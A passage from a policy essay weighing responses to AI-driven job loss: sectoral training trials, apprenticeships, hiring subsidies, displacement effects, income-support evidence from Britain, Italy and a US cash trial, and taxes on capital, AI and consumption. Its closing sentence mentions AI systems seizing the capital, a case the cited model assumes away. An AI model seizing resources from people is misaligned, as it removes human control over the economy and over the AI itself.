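Project QUEST has the longest record but the smallest sample, 410 adults at a single site, and its gains in years 13 and 14 were not statistically significant. It may also have helped people at the start of their careers less than it helped the average participant. The San Antonio Report, a local news site, reports that participants gained an average of $54,000 in total over 14 years, but that those who enrolled between the ages of 35 and 64 gained $139,000. If a third of the participants were in that group, the younger ones would have gained only about $11,500 each on average. Year Up, which takes only people aged 18 to 24, provides better evidence of what training can do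 for people starting their careers.

These trials show only what training does for people who pass a screening process. WorkAdvance applicants had to read and do mathematics at the level of a 12- to 16-year-old, depending on the provider, and some had to pass a drug test. Compulsory interviews and information sessions put off less motivated people. Katz and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the training would work for people who don't pass such a screen. Few participants had degrees, so the trials also provide little evidence about graduates.

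Later trials had mixed results. A manufacturing programme in Illinois raised earnings by 28% in the second year, but three health care programmes produced no detectable gain within three years. Those three hardly increased the amount of training people received, because members of the control group found courses elsewhere. The programmes also seem to have prepared people for lower-paid jobs than Project QUEST did. The US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse, which grades research, has also questioned the evidence for Project QUEST and Year Up, finding only one or two positive effects for each. A Brookings commentary attributes many of these weak results to the Clearinghouse's rules for judging studies.

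### Expanding a successful programme

San Antonio tried to offer something like Project QUEST citywide. Its Ready to Work programme began in 2022 with $236 million from a sales tax, and Project QUEST itself became one of the contractors. The city originally aimed to place 28,000 people in new jobs. According to the San Antonio Report, it has cut that goal to 15,600 and expects to fall slightly short of that by 2030. By spring 2026, 62% of participants were getting an approved job within six months, against a target of 80%. Project QUEST's rate was 60% in October 2024, no better than that of two other contractors, after it had taken on more people and more industries than ever before.

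Nobody knows how many of these people would have found such jobs without the training, so a low placement rate doesn't prove that the training failed, and the programme's successes are hard to judge too. City of San Antonio's *5,000 Careers Earned and Counting* (2026) reports an average pay rise of more than $33,500. This compares participants' pay before and after the programme, and many had been out of work or in poorly paid jobs that they might have left anyway. In the Project QUEST trial, which compared participants with a control group, the gain was about $6,000 a year.

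An economic study commissioned for the programme projected benefits of $11.8 billion over the lifetimes of about 11,000 people, or more than $1 million each. It assumed that all of them would earn higher wages, although only around 2,000 had been placed in jobs by then.

In a paper summarised by MDRC, the research organisation that ran the WorkAdvance trial, Hendra, Schaberg and Orrell argue that expansion works when new sites copy the original model closely and have stable funding. Ready to Work had stable funding, but it changed the model by adding industries and contractors.

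### Apprenticeships

Apprentices learn while doing a paid job. This would directly solve the problem of the graduate working in a supermarket, who lacks experience more than knowledge. The evidence for apprenticeships is weaker than for sectoral training because employers choose apprentices they expect to do well. Differences in outcomes between apprentices and other young people may therefore reflect that choice more than the training.

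Katz and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Alfonsi and others in Uganda, in which some disadvantaged young people trained at a firm and others spent the same amount of time on a vocational course that led to a certificate. The earnings gains from the course lasted longer. Other employers could recognise the certificate, whereas much of what the firms taught was useful mainly to those firms. An apprenticeship that ends in a recognised qualification might avoid this problem.

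Apprenticeships may also suit a stable economy better than a changing one. *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2017) compared men in 11 countries. Men with vocational education were more likely than those with general education to have a job when young, but less likely when older, probably because specific skills go out of date. The reversal was clearest in countries with large apprenticeship systems, such as Germany, Denmark and Switzerland. If AI makes skills go out of date faster, apprentices could lose their early advantage sooner.

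### Hiring subsidies and guaranteed jobs

Governments can also pay firms to hire beginners. Sweden cut the payroll tax that employers paid on young workers from about 31% to about 15% between 2007 and 2009. *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* (Saez, Schoefer and Seim, 2019) compared those workers with slightly older ones who did not qualify. Youth employment rose by 2 to 3 percentage points, and young workers' take-home wages did not change. In a later paper, the same economists found that people who had benefited were still more likely to be employed after they became too old for the subsidy, which is consistent with a first job leading to later ones.

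However, a subsidy on that scale might not be enough if AI greatly reduces the value of juniors' work. In the invented example of a firm that trains a junior for two years on $60,000 a year, halving the value of her routine work turned a profit of $10,000 into a loss of $60,000. A tax cut of 16 percentage points would save the firm about $19,000 over the two years. To break even, the firm would need a subsidy of $30,000 a year, half her salary.

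Training programmes also depend on employers having jobs to fill. San Antonio set aside $6 million to pay employers for training Ready to Work participants on the job, but employers used only about $1 million. The programme's director, Mike Ramsey, said firms had signed up expecting vacancies that never appeared.

A job guarantee avoids this problem by creating the job. Britain's Future Jobs Fund, which came close to a job guarantee, paid up to £6,500 each for six-month jobs from 2009 to 2011, mostly for unemployed people aged 18 to 24. In a 2012 evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions found that two years after starting, participants were 11 percentage points more likely to have an unsubsidised job than similar young people who had not taken part. The net cost to the government was about £3,100 per person, and the estimated net benefit to society was £7,750.

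The two groups may have differed in ways the evaluators could not observe, such as motivation. But the result suggests that even a temporary job can help somebody who has never had one.

### When one person's new job is another's lost one

Most of these studies can overstate a programme's benefit because they compare participants with people competing for the same jobs. Suppose 100 graduates in a town compete for 40 junior jobs, and a programme coaches 50 of them. If 24 of the coached graduates get jobs, the others get the remaining 16. A trial in the town would show success rates of 48% and 32%, an apparent gain of 16 points, although the coaching had created no jobs. Without it, 40% of each group would have found work, so the 16-point gap combines an 8-point gain for the coached graduates with an 8-point loss for the others.

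To detect this displacement, researchers need places where nobody received help. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied a French programme that gave young, educated jobseekers intensive help with finding work. They randomly assigned 235 local labour markets to have 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of eligible jobseekers get the help, then randomly chose the individuals within each market. This let them compare jobseekers who were not chosen in areas with the programme to those in areas without it.

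After eight months, people who got help with their job search were more likely to have a stable job than those who did not. But the advantage was temporary and came partly at the expense of people who did not get help, so the programme had very little net benefit. Displacement was worst where jobs were scarce and where participants competed mainly with other educated workers. Katz and colleagues add that there was no sign of it in towns with low unemployment, where the help may simply have filled vacancies faster.

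The supermarket graduate is more like the French participants than like anyone in the American trials. If junior programming jobs are scarce, coaching would probably help her partly by getting her a job that another applicant would otherwise have got.

Katz and colleagues expect sectoral training to cause less displacement because it teaches new skills as well as helping people apply for jobs, and directs them to growing occupations, where anyone they displace should have good alternatives. They made this argument in 2021, when IT was still growing quickly. It is less convincing for a field where employers have cut back on hiring beginners.

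A programme can still be useful if its participants displace other applicants. If a child from a poor family gets a job that would have gone to a child from a richer one, relative mobility rises even though the number of jobs stays the same. But the German results on status discordance suggest that the richer child's disappointment might lead to a vote for a radical party.

### Training for jobs that AI may remove

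Training people for an industry helps them find jobs only if its employers still hire beginners. Center for Urban Future's *Strengthening NYC's Entry-Level Tech Pathways in the Age of AI* (2026) finds that advertisements for entry-level technology jobs in New York City have fallen by 49% since 2022. Several training providers there, including some of the best known in the country, said the share of their participants who find jobs had dropped by a third or more. Their trainees now compete with Ivy League graduates and with laid-off workers who have two or three years' experience. NPower (2026), one of these providers, reports that employers want early-career applicants to have that much experience.

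A common argument for training programmes with close links to employers is that they can change what they teach. Per Scholas, for example, taught people to repair and refurbish computers in the early 2000s and had moved to a wider range of IT skills by the 2010s. Randomised trials found second-year earnings gains of 35% for the earlier course and 26% for the later one.

Short courses also have less time to go out of date. If New York's advertisements fell at a constant percentage rate over four years, they would fall by about 5% during a 15-week course, 28% during Project QUEST's 23 months, and the full 49% during a four-year degree.

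But a training provider can only follow demand that exists, and close links with employers don't help much when the employers are unsure what jobs they will need to fill. Launchpad Philly opened in 2022 to teach coding to high school students and recent graduates, and AI disrupted its plans before its first group had finished. *A program that taught Philly kids to code* (Redelmeier, 2026) describes how Launchpad is rewriting its curriculum and adding more work experience. Its director, Dannyelle Austin, recalls realising that "we don't know what the jobs are".

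Sectoral training programmes can target some areas of growing demand. In New York, entry-level advertisements that ask for AI skills have risen by 20% since 2022, and entry-level advertisements in the occupations least exposed to AI have risen by 21%. Per Scholas' *AI is redefining entry-level tech roles* reports that more of its graduates got a first job in 2025 than in any earlier year. This is a count, not a rate, so the increase could reflect a larger number of trainees. No trial has yet tested a sectoral programme in the current job market.

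Some young people are retraining without waiting for programmes to adapt. Yoder (2026), in *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs*, reports on people leaving office work for teaching, health care and the trades. Sectoral programmes already train people for health care, and their failures there show that an occupation safe from automation can still pay badly.

### Measures adopted in 2025 and 2026

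In late 2025 the British government announced a guaranteed six-month paid placement for people aged 18 to 21 who had been on Universal Credit, the main welfare benefit, for 18 months without working or studying. The first placements were due in spring 2026, so it is too early to know whether they lead to lasting jobs, though the Future Jobs Fund gives some reason for optimism. But the guarantee covers only the long-term unemployed, so a graduate working in a supermarket would not qualify.

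In the United States, a 2025 law extended Pell Grants, the main federal grants for poorer students, to job training courses of 8 to 15 weeks from July 2026. To qualify, a course must show that at least 70% of its students finish and that at least 70% of those who finish find work within about six months. The rule should keep public money away from courses that don't lead to jobs, but it could also cut off funding for good courses during a hiring slump. If a provider that used to place 80% of its students loses a third of its placements, as some in New York have, its rate drops to 53%. Providers could protect their rates by admitting only the applicants most likely to succeed, who need the training least.

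Neither measure directly changes a firm's reason for not hiring junior office workers. The Pell rules pay for training before the job, and the British placements reach people only after a long spell on benefits. A wage subsidy for first jobs in exposed occupations would come closer to changing that reason, but it might pay firms for many people they would have hired anyway. The Swedish results come from a tax cut that covered young workers in every occupation rather than only exposed ones.

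### Effects on beliefs and votes

There is almost no direct evidence on the second test. The results that Katz and colleagues review cover credentials, jobs and earnings, but not whether people who got a place became more hopeful about mobility. A San Antonio spokesman told the San Antonio Report that many parents say their success has opened their children's eyes to what is possible. That is an example of the tunnel effect, but the claim comes from the city that runs the programme.

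Beliefs about opportunity may not follow earnings closely. A selective programme turns many applicants away, adding to the rejections they have already had. Weber's experiment suggests that people who do well credit themselves and do not revise their view of society. A Year Up graduate may therefore credit her own effort without concluding that the country offers more opportunity than she thought.

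At least two studies are relevant to the third test, though neither concerns AI. In *Costly Jobs*, Margalit (2011) studied Americans who lost work to foreign competition and could receive retraining and income support from the government. President George W. Bush lost votes in 2004 in counties with more of these layoffs, but lost fewer where the government had approved more of the affected workers for help. Because the study compares counties, it cannot separate the effect of training from that of income support, or either from other differences between counties.

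The other study is a randomised trial. In 2008 the Ugandan government invited groups of young people to apply for grants of nearly $400 per person to learn a trade and start a business, and chose 265 of 535 eligible groups at random. Four years later, the programme had raised employment by 17% and earnings by 38%. Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala (2018), in *Do Anti-Poverty Programs Sway Voters?*, found that recipients were no more likely to support the ruling party. If anything, they campaigned and voted slightly more for the opposition, perhaps because they no longer depended on the government's favours. So a programme can easily pass the first test without winning support for the government that paid for it. It is not known whether the same would be true in a rich democracy, where fewer voters rely on such favours.

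Slow results may also reduce support for a government. In San Antonio, 77% of voters approved the tax for Ready to Work, but by a recent race for county judge the programme was being criticised. San Antonio Current quotes Sakai complaining in a debate of "$200 million for 3,200 jobs". The comparison was unfair because thousands of people were still in training, but the city had invited it by promising so much.

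American states keep records of who voted in each election. At little cost, researchers could match these records to the people who won or lost a place in the training trials and see whether a better career makes people more likely to vote. The records would not show whom people voted for, or whether they had come to think that others could get ahead too.

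## Income support and shared ownership of capital

If firms stop needing beginners, no training scheme can find careers for all of them, but a government can still send them money. The supermarket graduate might accept it in place of the career she wanted, or take it and stay just as angry. Elections held after governments cut or increased support provide some evidence of which is more likely, as does an American experiment with cash payments.

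### Benefit cuts and the Brexit vote

From 2010 a Conservative-led government cut British welfare spending. District-level spending per person fell by 23.4% in real terms over five years, with cuts ranging from 6.2% to 46.3% across districts. *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (Fetzer 2019) used these differences to estimate how the cuts affected support for the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which wanted Britain to leave the European Union.

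A 2013 estimate that Fetzer used put the expected loss from the cuts at £914 a year per working-age adult in Blackpool and £177 in the City of London. Fetzer compared how UKIP's support changed in places with large losses and places with small ones. If UKIP had gained 15 points in the first group and 7 in the second, for example, this method would attribute the 8-point difference to the cuts. The actual estimates range from 3.5 to 11.9 points, depending partly on the type of election.

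Areas that voted for UKIP also tended to vote Leave in the 2016 referendum. From this link, Fetzer calculates that support for Leave would have been at least 6 points lower without the cuts. Leave won by 3.8 points, so a shift of 2 points from Leave to Remain would have changed the result. But Fetzer's estimate assumes that the votes UKIP gained because of the cuts turned into Leave votes at the usual rate.

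A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, also called *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019), describes the argument as fairly convincing but offers two alternative explanations. The districts with the deepest cuts may have been moving towards UKIP anyway, or economic conditions may have affected voters across the country rather than district by district.

Fetzer's data on individuals partly address the first point. They cover people from a survey of 40,000 households before and after particular cuts, such as the "bedroom tax", which reduced housing benefit for social tenants with a spare bedroom. Affected tenants fell behind with their rent and became more likely to support UKIP. More generally, people exposed to the cuts also became more likely to say that they have no say in what the government does and that public officials do not care.

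Baccini and Sattler (2020) found the same pattern beyond Britain, in Western countries since the early 1990s. Austerity raised populist votes in regions with many low-skilled workers and manufacturing jobs, but had little effect in other regions.

### Regional funds and the citizens' income in Italy

If cuts increase populist voting, extra money might reduce it. The European Union gives much more aid to regions whose output per head is below 75% of the EU average. In *Populist Voting and Losers’ Discontent*, Albanese, Barone and de Blasio (2019) compared Italian towns on either side of the border between regions that qualified and regions that did not. Towns within 50 kilometres of the border were similar in geography, population, industry and exposure to immigration and trade, but those on the qualifying southern side received about €125 more per resident each year.

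Albanese and colleagues scored each town's vote in the 2013 election using experts' ratings of how populist each party was. In the published version, they estimate that the extra money reduced this score by about 9% of its average, up from 5% in the working paper. The effect was the same whether the money went to public works, subsidies or local services.

The aid also reduced turnout by 9 percentage points, according to a column on the economics site VoxEU. Populist parties lost votes but other parties gained none, so the aid may have led angry voters to stay home without winning them over.

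The apparent source of the money may also matter. Albanese and colleagues cite two studies that found no effect of EU funds on the Brexit vote. One of them suggests that British voters saw the funds as a foreign handout. Some losses are also hard to make up for with cash. Leonardi and Fregoni (2024) found that hospital closures in Italian towns were clearly related to populist votes in three elections, while their measure of economic distress was only weakly related.

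In 2019 an Italian government led by the populist Five Star Movement introduced the citizens' income, a benefit for poor households whose members had to look for work. The party's share of the vote fell from 32.7% in 2018 to 15.4% in 2022, but it held up in southern areas where many people received the benefit. Commentators concluded that recipients had voted to keep the benefit.

Azzollini and Baldassarri (2023), in *It's the (local) economy, stupid!*, tested this by combining a post-election survey with local data. After they controlled for local conditions, recipients were no more likely than their neighbours to vote for the party. People in areas with many recipients were more likely to vote for it whether or not they received the benefit themselves, perhaps because the benefit helped the local economy. Across municipalities, an extra 1% of residents on the benefit was associated with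 a vote share about half a percentage point higher for the party. This link may not be causal, because it disappears when the comparison is limited to municipalities with similar unemployment and poverty.

### A thousand dollars a month

All this evidence concerns money from governments, so it mixes the effect of being richer with the effect of being grateful to politicians or angry at them. An American trial reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) separated the two. Two non-profit organisations in Texas and Illinois gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 randomly chosen people aged 21 to 40 with low incomes, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment raised household income by about 40%. Few of the 122 American pilots reviewed in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and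 Mayhew, 2026) have given people as much money for as long.

Vivalt and colleagues found little sign that the money helped people advance by letting them turn down bad jobs, study or start a business. Recipients who were out of work stayed out for 0.8 months longer than the control group's average of 7.8 months, but did not find better jobs, and the results rule out wage gains of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients showed more interest in starting businesses but were no more likely to start one. The money had no significant effect on education, though the estimates were larger for younger participants. Well-being improved in the first year and then returned to the control group's level.

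*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, by David Broockman and co-authors, reports how the same payments affected recipients' politics. The payments had no detectable effect on turnout and largely left political preferences unchanged, even though richer Americans vote more and hold more conservative economic views. Trust in government and support for democracy did not change either. Recipients felt slightly warmer towards their own and other racial groups, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and towards their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the money. The researchers think this is because people in a better mood rate everyone a little higher.

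OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, the trial team's summary, suggests that government payments affect politics mainly because people credit or blame the government for them. This would explain why British tenants who lost housing benefit turned against the governing party, while Americans who received an anonymous gift hardly changed politically. It also fits Margalit's finding that George W. Bush lost fewer votes where the government helped more of the workers displaced by trade.

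The trial is still a poor test of a permanent basic income. Recipients knew the payments would stop after three years, and almost everyone around them had to work for a living. *On the UBI Paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that we can learn little from the results about a world in which people cannot find useful work, where working less would no longer be a drawback.

Cash may affect children more than adults. A casino in western North Carolina shared part of its profits with some local families but not others. Children from the poorer families who received the money voted more as adults, while their parents' voting did not change, according to *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2018). In the $1,000 trial, parents spent more on their children and said they supervised them more closely, according to *The Impact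 of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025). A basic income could therefore do more for the mobility of the next generation than for adults whose careers are already blocked.

The economist Guido Tabellini gives a theoretical reason why disappointed adults might not want income support. In his model, people judge their income against what they expected, and those who have fallen short become willing to gamble. Someone who expected to earn $70,000 may see a guaranteed $45,000 as a loss and prefer a politician who seems to offer even odds of $70,000 or $20,000. Very disappointed voters can then join the very rich in supporting a risky candidate who promises lower taxes. If the model is right, income support will calm disappointed people only if it comes close to what their expected careers would have paid.

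### A budget for a basic income

A basic income on that scale would be expensive, and who could pay for it depends on how much of national income still goes to workers. Suppose national income is $100,000 per adult, with $65,000 from wages and $35,000 from capital. Automation then doubles national income but cuts wages to $20,000 per adult. The table shows the tax needed to give every adult a basic income, ignoring all other public spending and any effect of the tax on work, saving or tax avoidance.

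| | Before automation | After, with the same payment | After, with the payment kept at 20% of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income per adult | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Tax rate if only wages are taxed | 31% | 100% | Impossible |
| Tax rate if only capital income is taxed | 57% | 11% | 22% |
| Average wage plus basic income, before tax | $85,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |

A tax on wages raises less revenue as automation reduces wage income, which is when the revenue is most needed. A tax on capital looks punishing before automation but modest afterwards, when there is far more capital income to tax.

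The bottom row is less encouraging. An average worker who owned no capital earned $65,000 before automation, without any basic income. After automation, that worker has $60,000, even with the larger payment and no tax on wages, although the country is twice as rich. Restoring the original $65,000 would take a payment of $45,000 and a capital tax of 25%. Somebody with no job would then have only $45,000.

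### Taxes on capital, AI and consumption

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare the main proposals in a theoretical model. In the model, production requires physical capital, including computer chips and robots, and instructions, which people or AI can provide. Once AI can do all the thinking, its owners can copy it onto every available machine. Software is then plentiful but hardware is scarce, so nearly all income goes to whoever owns the hardware.

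A tax on AI, such as a "token tax" on the use of AI models, could reduce inequality for a while, but in the long run the software's share of income shrinks towards zero, and so does the revenue. Taxes on chips and robots would keep raising money because chips and robots are scarce. Voters may still accept AI taxes more readily than ordinary redistribution, as the experiment with videos of AI at work suggested.

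However, the model leaves out monopoly. AI software might remain very profitable if a few companies could keep prices high. Jackson and Kanik (2026) model that case in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*. At first, a monopolist's profits grow more slowly than the losses of the workers AI replaces, so a tax on profits alone cannot compensate those workers. The government also has to tax workers whose pay AI has raised, such as machine-learning engineers. Later, profits grow large enough that taxing them is sufficient to cover the losses.

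The best tax also depends on the aim. If the aim is to keep displaced workers at their old standard of living, the tax rate on the winners first rises and then falls, because a small share of a very large income is eventually enough. The rate has to keep rising if every worker is to get an equal share of the gains. But Jackson and Kanik assume that people always build the AI and that taxing their wages does not discourage them from working. If AI could build itself, there would be no such wages to tax.

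Growiec and colleagues describe research by Korinek and Lockwood, who favour taxing consumption during the transition because a steady consumption tax does not discourage investment. If people consume 80% of national income, funding a basic income worth 20% of national income would require a tax equal to 25% of consumption. The tax would have to rise to 40% if the owners of capital reinvested so much that consumption fell to 50% of national income. It would fail if AI systems used most of what the economy produced to build more machines.

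All these results follow from assumptions about technology and markets. No country has tested any of them in an economy where wages are a small share of income.

### Public funds and capital grants

A government can make everybody an owner of capital instead of taxing the current owners. A public investment fund holds shares in companies and pays the returns to citizens as a dividend. Universal basic capital, as Growiec and colleagues define it, gives each person a right to part of the country's capital income. In the budget example, a fund that owned 22% of all capital would raise as much as a 22% tax on capital income.

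The difficulty is acquiring the capital. At a pre-automation return of 5%, an annual dividend of $20,000 requires a fund of $400,000 per adult. A government that saved 2% of national income each year and reinvested the returns would take 49 years to build this fund, so taxpayers would pay long before most of them received a dividend. Garman proposes a quicker method, which is to make large firms hand over some of their shares at existing shareholders' expense. Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays the best-known public dividend, paid $1,606 per person in 2019, about a twelfth of the $20,000 in this example.

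A capital grant gives each person a lump sum on reaching adulthood. If one adult in 60 turns 18 each year, a grant of $120,000 costs 2% of national income, a tenth as much as the $20,000 basic income. But at a 5% return, the grant yields only $6,000 a year, which is too little to live on.

The grant's advantage is that a young woman could use it to pay for training, start a business or move to a city with better jobs. The Ugandan grants worked in much this way, but they did so because people could still earn a living from a trade. Under full automation, she could only invest the money. If another 18-year-old inherited $1.2 million and also got the grant, he would start with eleven times as much, and equal returns would not narrow the gap.

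Growiec and colleagues argue that people must not be able to sell or accumulate their basic capital, because inequality would return if they could. That rule protects the poorest but also prevents anyone from using their share to get ahead. The table compares the proposals.

| Proposal | Who pays | When wages are a small share of income | Chance of rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income from wage taxes | Workers | Revenue collapses | Time to study or search, but no better jobs in the US trial |
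| Basic income from capital taxes | Owners of capital | Revenue grows | Narrower gaps, but a flat tax leaves the same people on top |
| Basic income from AI taxes | AI companies and their customers | Revenue shrinks in the model by Growiec and colleagues | Much the same as for capital taxes while revenue lasts |
| Basic income from consumption taxes | Everyone who spends | Works unless most output is reinvested | Little direct effect on ranks |
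| Public fund or basic capital | Taxpayers or existing shareholders | Dividends grow with capital income | Everyone's income rises together, ranks stay much the same |
| Capital grant | Depends on the tax | Affordable if the tax falls on capital | Better while skills and small businesses still pay |

Most of these policies can therefore guarantee absolute mobility in a growing economy but do little for relative mobility.

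A dividend tied to capital income might still restore something like the tunnel effect. Unlike a fixed payment, it would let the graduate expect her own income to rise when AI companies succeed, so ∂f/∂b in Rothschild's notation is positive by design. None of the trials can show whether a yearly rise that everyone gets would feel like getting ahead.

### Objections about cost and work

The tax rates in the budget example assume that capital stays in the country, but its owners could move it abroad. Growiec and colleagues think that capital taxes, basic income and basic capital would all work better if countries coordinated. Garman would base each company's contribution on its sales within the country, so a company could not avoid contributing by moving its headquarters. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that governments auction permits to build robots and computing capacity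 and pay out the proceeds as a dividend. Companies would have to pay before the machines existed, which would make evasion harder. Land cannot be moved abroad to avoid a tax, but income from natural resources is less than 5% of national income.

Another worry is that people will stop working. In the $1,000 trial, recipients worked one to two hours less a week and were 4.1 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Their income apart from the payments fell by about $1,800 a year, or 16 cents for each extra dollar they received, and they spent most of the time they gained on leisure. This moderate effect matters while the economy still needs workers, especially if young people miss years of work experience, but it matters much less if machines can do the work. A permanent payment could reduce work more than one that people know will end, and the taxes to fund it could discourage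 work further.

### Losing the status that comes with a job

Even a generous payment might not replace what people get from work besides money. In the survey by Jacobs, most workers said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would refuse even 120% of their salary. That fifth was similar in size among low, middle and high earners. Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary if many jobs disappear but may still not make up for the loss of purpose, companionship and standing.

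People may find these elsewhere. Workers who mainly valued their job for its status were willing to leave for less money than any other group, and 55% of them said they would then start a business or look for another job. Most of those who valued the work itself said they would volunteer or care for others. But both groups were answering a hypothetical question about choosing to leave jobs they already had. The supermarket graduate has not been offered that choice in the career she trained for. Starting a business would also be a poor route to status if AI-run firms could undercut it. The $1,000 trial produced some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, which suggests that money alone had not replaced it for them.

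### Depending on whoever controls the payments

People who live on transfers depend on whoever sets the amount. Workers can strike or change employers, but people with no useful labour to withhold can only vote. An elected government can quickly reduce support that people rely on, as the British cuts show, and the unelected rulers in Leventoğlu's model cannot commit to keep paying either.

Supporters of shared ownership reply that property is harder to take away than a benefit. Under a basic income funded by capital taxes, a small group still owns the capital and has an incentive to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than profits. If each citizen owned a share, the payment would rise with capital income without a yearly political decision. A single public fund offers less protection, since the government that runs it could spend the money elsewhere or use its shares to reward friendly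 companies. Individual accounts would spread control of the shares more widely, though a future parliament could still change the rules.

Each of these safeguards works only if courts and governments keep enforcing people's property rights. Growiec and colleagues assume that people remain in control of AI, because if AI systems seized the capital, no human tax or dividend would have any effect.
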